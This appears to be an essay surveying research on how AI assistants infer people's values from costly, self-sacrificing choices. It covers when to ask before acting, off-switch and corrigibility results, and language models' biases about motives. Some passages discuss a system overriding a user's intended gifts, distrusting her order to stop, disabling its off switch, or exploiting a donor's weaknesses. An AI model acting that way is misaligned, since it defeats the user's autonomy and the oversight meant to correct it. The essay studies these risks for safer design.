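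Much current work on learning values still relies on weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) first learns what each value means in practice from experts' comparisons of how well different courses of action serve it. It then uses IRL to find how much weight a particular agent gives to each value. Keeping the values separate improves on a single unexplained reward because a person can inspect and dispute the weights. But the agent's reward is a weighted sum, so enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. The paper calls the model "fundamentally consequentialist", meaning that it judges acts by how far they promote each value and contains no absolute duties.

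One of their tests simulates firefighters who balance professionalism, or good practice, against "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible. Evacuating people from a fierce fire in a poorly understood building serves proximity but puts the firefighter's own life at risk. The method recovered the weights on these two values almost exactly, to within 0.002. This was a favourable test, because the simulated firefighters chose by weighted sums, as the method assumes, and the algorithm was given their full policies rather than a sample of their behaviour.

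A firefighter with a rule against leaving anyone behind would be harder to describe. If the system observes him repeatedly entering buildings at great risk, it can fit this behaviour only by giving nearly all the weight to proximity. It would then predict that he neglects good practice even when following it a little more would reduce proximity only slightly, though he may be the most careful member of his crew whenever nobody is trapped.

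The model also represents social norms only through their effects, such as the chance that somebody will detect and punish a violation. If punishment stopped, the model would predict that a firefighter whose other values favoured breaking the norm would start to break it, even if he had followed it because he thought it was right.

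## Acting while the reading is still uncertain

At eleven at night, a woman's payment assistant sees her enter a $500 gift to a flood appeal. She may have meant $500 or $50. Finding out by watching how she gives at other prices would take weeks, and the payment goes out at midnight. The assistant can let the gift through, block it, or wake her up and ask.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the gift is an error, by whatever standard the designer fixed in advance. Let L1 be what she loses if the system honours an error, and L2 what she loses, by her own values, if it overrides a gift she meant. A question costs her q in time and annoyance, and for now we assume that it always reveals the truth. The expected losses are:

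- honour the gift: p × L1
- override it: (1 − p) × L2
- ask: q

The system should ask the giver whether she meant the gift when asking has a lower expected loss than honouring or overriding it. Suppose the probability p that the gift is a mistake is 0.1. Honouring a mistaken gift loses $500 (L1), overriding an intended one loses $200 (L2), and asking loses $5 (q). Honouring the gift then loses $50 on average and overriding it loses $180, so the system should ask. With these losses, asking is best for any p from 1% to 97.5%. If she doesn't answer the phone, the system should honour the gift as long as p is below L2/(L1 + L2), which is about 29%.

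For a $10 gift with losses a fiftieth as large, a $5 question is never worth asking, however unsure the system is. A fixed confidence threshold therefore works badly, because being 90% sure is enough for the small gift but not for the large one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to many possible goals and answers. It defines a question's value as the expected result of acting after the answer minus the expected result of acting now, and its system asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. In tests with language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the system matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do with full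 information.

The cost q also depends on how many other questions the person gets, because someone who gets forty a day stops reading them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as a limited supply that several tasks share. Suppose the system can ask our donor only one question today and is also unsure about a $20 gift, with p at 50%, L1 at $20 and L2 at $8. A truthful answer about the $20 gift saves $4 on average, and one about the $500 gift saves $50. The system should ask about the $500 gift, even though it is much less uncertain about that gift.

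Sometimes it is better to act first and let the person object. Suppose the system sends the $500 but gives her a day to cancel, cancelling takes effort worth $2 to her, and she notices 95% of her errors. The expected loss is 0.1 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 500), or $2.69, which is less than the $5 cost of asking. If she notices only 90%, the loss rises to $5.18 and asking is slightly better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions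 as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in these tests, and they may answer more patiently than a real person would late at night.

A day to cancel is no help with a kidney. For sacrifices that nobody can undo, the system has to get its answer beforehand.

### When the answer may be wrong

People do not always tell the truth about their gifts, and sometimes they don't know it. A donor who typed an extra zero may glance at the screen and confirm the amount. Another who intended to give the full amount may back out because being asked to confirm it makes her feel foolish.

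Suppose that 70% of people who made an error say so when asked, and that 5% of people who meant their gift say it was an error. If the system follows the answer, it honours a mistaken gift 3% of the time, which adds $15 to the expected loss, and blocks an intended gift 4.5% of the time, which adds $9. With the $5 for the question, the total is $29. Asking is still better than honouring the gift without asking, but it now saves $21 instead of $45.

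Now suppose that only 40% of people whose gift was an error admit it when asked, and that 20% of people who meant theirs back out. Then only 18% of those who call the gift an error are right, because far more people meant their gifts. That is below the 29% at which overriding becomes the better choice, so the calculation favors sending the money whatever she answers, and asking her is useless. But a system that sent $500 after its owner had said no would be intolerable, so if it cannot improve the question, it would do better not to ask.

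Asking again helps only if the second answer can go wrong independently of the first. If a man's mother is reading over his shoulder, he will confirm his gift ten times, but he might answer differently by text message the next day.

Some people have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system gives the Christmas night shift to whichever nurse minds it least. Every nurse then benefits from exaggerating how much she minds, and if only one answers honestly, she works every Christmas. According to *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), earlier work on learning from preferences has largely assumed that people report them truthfully. The VCG mechanism, which comes from economics, charges each person for the loss their report causes others, so no one gains by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning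 from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly aims to prevent people whose comparisons train language models from gaining by misreporting. Such rules can remove the motive to lie, but they can't correct the report of a nurse who has persuaded herself that she doesn't mind.

### Keeping several explanations open

A system that cannot ask, or cannot trust the answer, can do worse by acting on the most probable explanation than by weighing each explanation by its probability. In the earlier example, Ruth values what other people gain, and Carl's planner adds the same concern although he doesn't value it. A hundred gifts of $10 that each bring a stranger $30 leave Ruth $500 better off and Carl $1,000 worse off. If a system is 60% sure that it is working for Ruth and acts on that explanation alone, it sets up the gifts. If it weighs both explanations, it calculates 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 1,000, an expected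 loss of $100, and does not set them up.

The larger difference is in how much the system values asking a question. While it considers both explanations possible, a truthful answer is worth up to $300, because the system could then make the gifts for Ruth and not for Carl. Once it has settled on Ruth, it values any question at $0, because it predicts that every answer will agree with its conclusion. It will also tend to dismiss any complaint as noise.

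Assistance games build this uncertainty into a machine's goal. A person and a machine act in the same setting and share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The machine does well only if it serves the true function, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which a model learns to produce answers that human raters like. Raters score one answer at a time, which discourages the model from asking questions or hedging.

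Planning under such uncertainty is hard to compute, and for years researchers solved only toy versions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that had to help build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person wanted. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158 while the two finished more of the house. In one case it built the walls too tall, saw a human player break a single block, and removed the rest of the extra layer. Real players found it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the method still faces the planner problem because it needs an accurate model of how people behave, and building a house doesn't involve giving anything up for someone else.

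Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows this for a robot that is unsure what a fairly rational human wants. In the gift example, the system can propose the hundred gifts and let each person decide. If Ruth says yes and Carl says no, the expected gain is 0.6 × 500, or $300, whereas going ahead without asking has an expected loss of $100. If each of them decides wrongly with probability e, the expected gain is 300 − 700e, so deferring is still better than doing nothing as long as e is below about 43%. But the Carl described earlier always says yes, which makes deferring no better than going ahead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that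 may not be enough.

Self-sacrifice poses a particular danger because a system that has classed a woman's gifts as mistakes also has grounds to distrust her when she tells it to stop blocking them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that when people err, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. They also examine what happens when the robot has the wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational the person is, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

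Keeping a second explanation open also doesn't help if evidence can barely change its probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows one at the side or on top. The person places one at the side. A standard IRL robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, so it treats this move as only twice as likely under the right shape as under the wrong one. If it began more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it still favours that shape, and nothing she does can prevent the robot from building it. Similarly, if a system starts out 70% sure that a woman's gifts are slips, and another gift is twice as likely to come from somebody who means it, the system will still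 be 54% sure after that gift.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose some moves to tell it something. In a certain class of games, a person can then make her goal clear in one move, whatever the robot believed before. Critics object that people may not act with the robot in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even then, this robot responds more readily to what people do.

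A system that takes Carl into account can also predict that a sad face will make him give. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a machine with goals of its own is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when it knows their values. A machine that knows only Carl's values has to offer him something he wants. So the part of a system that works out Carl's weaknesses should not share them with the part that raises funds.

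### Choosing the question

If the system decides to ask a question, it should pick one for which its explanations predict different answers. "Would you give $10 if the stranger got $40?" is useless for telling Ruth from Carl, because they would say yes equally often. "Would you like me to remind you of your budget before you give?" is better, because Carl has a reason to want the reminder.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, present a system that asks about whatever a person's earlier behaviour left unclear. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget about the distance to other people. The system keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about distance to people, and asks the user to choose between movements that differ in that distance. In simulation, the movements it chose after five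 questions scored 13% higher on average than those of a standard method, and the best case, after four questions, was 30.8% higher. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which aspect the robot was unsure about also helped.

Applied to gifts, the method would suit a donor who always checks the price but has never looked at what the charity does with the money. But when the explanations led people to attend only to the aspect in doubt, their answers did not show how they balanced it against everything else, and one participant said they weren't sure how much weight to give it. A donor who is told "please think about what the recipient gains" will answer that a larger gain is better. To learn how much she would give up for that gain, the system has to include her own cost in the question.

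### What language models assume about people who give

Many assistants are now language models. How they interpret an act of self-sacrifice depends on what they learned in training, since no one gives them a value for p.

Language models tend to assume that people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), models predicted which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble worth more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. People make the same assumption about one another, and when the task was to infer someone's preferences from their choices, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. These are old models, but HSE University's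 *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports a similar tendency in guessing games, where ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they expected too much logic from their opponents.

Models seem to assume that people are less selfish than they are. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict…*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) tested how well chatbots predict what people do in dictator games and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism.

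Two studies examine how language models judge the motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for services he never provided. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people. On a six-point scale, the models rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his hostility 1.07 points lower. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, while every model rated him as more eager. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found the same charitable pattern in four recent Claude models whenever the doctor reported the fraud.

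These two studies show only that models and people disagree, because human ratings of whistleblowers are not ground truth. The games are better evidence of a bias because researchers can compare predictions with what people did.

Wu and Shi also used detectors trained to read each motive from the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B. The model's ratings agreed with these internal readings for self-interest and hostility, but were well above them for duty and concern for others. When the model explained a similar case in its own words, it named a hostile motive in at most 1% of answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people. After the researchers added a sentence about a grudge, the model's rate rose to between 55% and 93%.

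A model with both tendencies will usually interpret a costly act as deliberate and kind. That interpretation fits the typical kidney donor, but it is the wrong starting point for a spouse who resigned because her husband threatened to take the children. The model is unlikely to infer the threat unless somebody mentions it, so a designer should give the model whatever is known about pressure on the person, or have it ask about such pressure. Neither whistleblower study had the models judge whether the act was a mistake.

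### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which relies mostly on judgement rather than rules. It asks Claude to respect people's autonomy, which an unofficial *Glossary* of its terms explains as their right to make informed decisions about matters within their own lives. It also asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at the moment. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, the constitution says Claude should generally lean towards autonomy.

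The Model Spec is OpenAI's framework for model behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company says its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom alongside following instructions and behaving safely. The Spec also forbids models to encourage self-harm.

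Suppose a student asks for help with a letter donating her savings to famine relief. Under either document, a model could ask whether she has kept enough for rent and then help her write it. Both documents govern advice and assistance. They contain no method for inferring values from a record of behaviour, so they don't provide an error model or a value for p. The designer of a system that moves the student's money without asking her first would still have to supply both.

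### From one person's sacrifice to everyone's

So far the system has served one person at a time, but many systems serve thousands. Such a system treats generous people badly if it takes the natural step of adding up the reward functions it has inferred and maximising the total.

Suppose a system that maximizes total utility has $100 to divide between Ruth, whose altruism weight is 0.5, and Sam, whose weight is 0. A dollar for Ruth adds 1 to the total, since Sam doesn't care whether she gets it. A dollar for Sam adds 1.5, because he values it at 1 and Ruth values his having it at 0.5. The system therefore gives Sam everything, and Ruth loses her share because she is more altruistic than he is. She would not have chosen this herself, since she would rather have a dollar than see Sam get it.

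One remedy is to divide the money according to how each person would benefit personally, and to use Ruth's altruism weight only when acting for her with her own share. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method could help because it estimates people's intrinsic rewards separately from their concern for others. One objection is that this division ignores something Ruth cares about, but she can still choose to give Sam part of her $50.

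Averaging weights across people also causes errors. Suppose ten nurses in a hundred put a weight of 1.5 on their colleagues' gains and the other ninety put a weight of 0.1. The average is 0.24, so a system that applied it to everyone would have any nurse take a $20 loss whenever colleagues gained $100. Each time, a nurse with the lower weight would be $10 worse off by her own values. Even a perfect estimate for each nurse would not settle what the system may require of her, because valuing a sacrifice is different from owing it. A nurse who gives up her Christmas on principle may hold that the principle binds only her. And her willingness to give it up for a colleague who asked doesn't mean that a scheduling system may take it.

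Predictions about groups make this worse. If daughters in the data care for ageing parents more often than sons do, a system may infer that daughters value caring and send them the next request for care. Some will agree because refusing is unpleasant, as some householders did in DellaVigna, List and Malmendier's study of door-to-door fundraising, and their agreement becomes new data. A system can reasonably tell people that others have made a sacrifice and let them volunteer, provided they can decline without anyone knowing.

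### The case against discounting sacrifice

Discounting gifts but not refusals can make people look more selfish than they are. Suppose a woman can give up $10 to bring a stranger $30, and does so on 20 occasions out of 100, as someone with an altruism weight of 0.2 and a noise scale of $2.89 would. A cautious designer throws out half of her gifts as possible errors and keeps all 80 refusals. With the same noise scale, the fitted weight falls from 0.2 to 0.13. The system then offers her fewer chances to give, records fewer gifts, and counts the drop as evidence for the lower weight. Across millions of users, such a system would underestimate people's altruism and help to make them more selfish.

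The asking rule can bring in the same bias through its inputs. L1 is easy to measure, because the $500 is on the bank statement. L2 is the value she placed on helping, and a designer who has no figure for it may enter a small one. If L2 is set at $20 instead of $200, the expected loss from overriding the gift appears to be only $18, compared with $50 for honouring it. When the system can't reach her, it will then block a gift that it is 90% sure she meant.

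Those who worry about pressure and servility can answer that a system which accepts every sacrifice as intended is also biased, and that this bias harms people like the deferential wife. Language models already lean towards generous readings, so designers who build on them may not need to push them further that way. But neither point justifies checking gifts for error and never checking refusals. The system can keep doubtful choices and count each one in proportion to the chance that the person meant it. If every gift and every refusal has a 10% chance of being an error, the discounts cancel and the woman's weight stays at 0.2. If refusals are errors more often than gifts are, her weight should rise, but the system can find out whether they are only by sometimes asking people about the money they kept.
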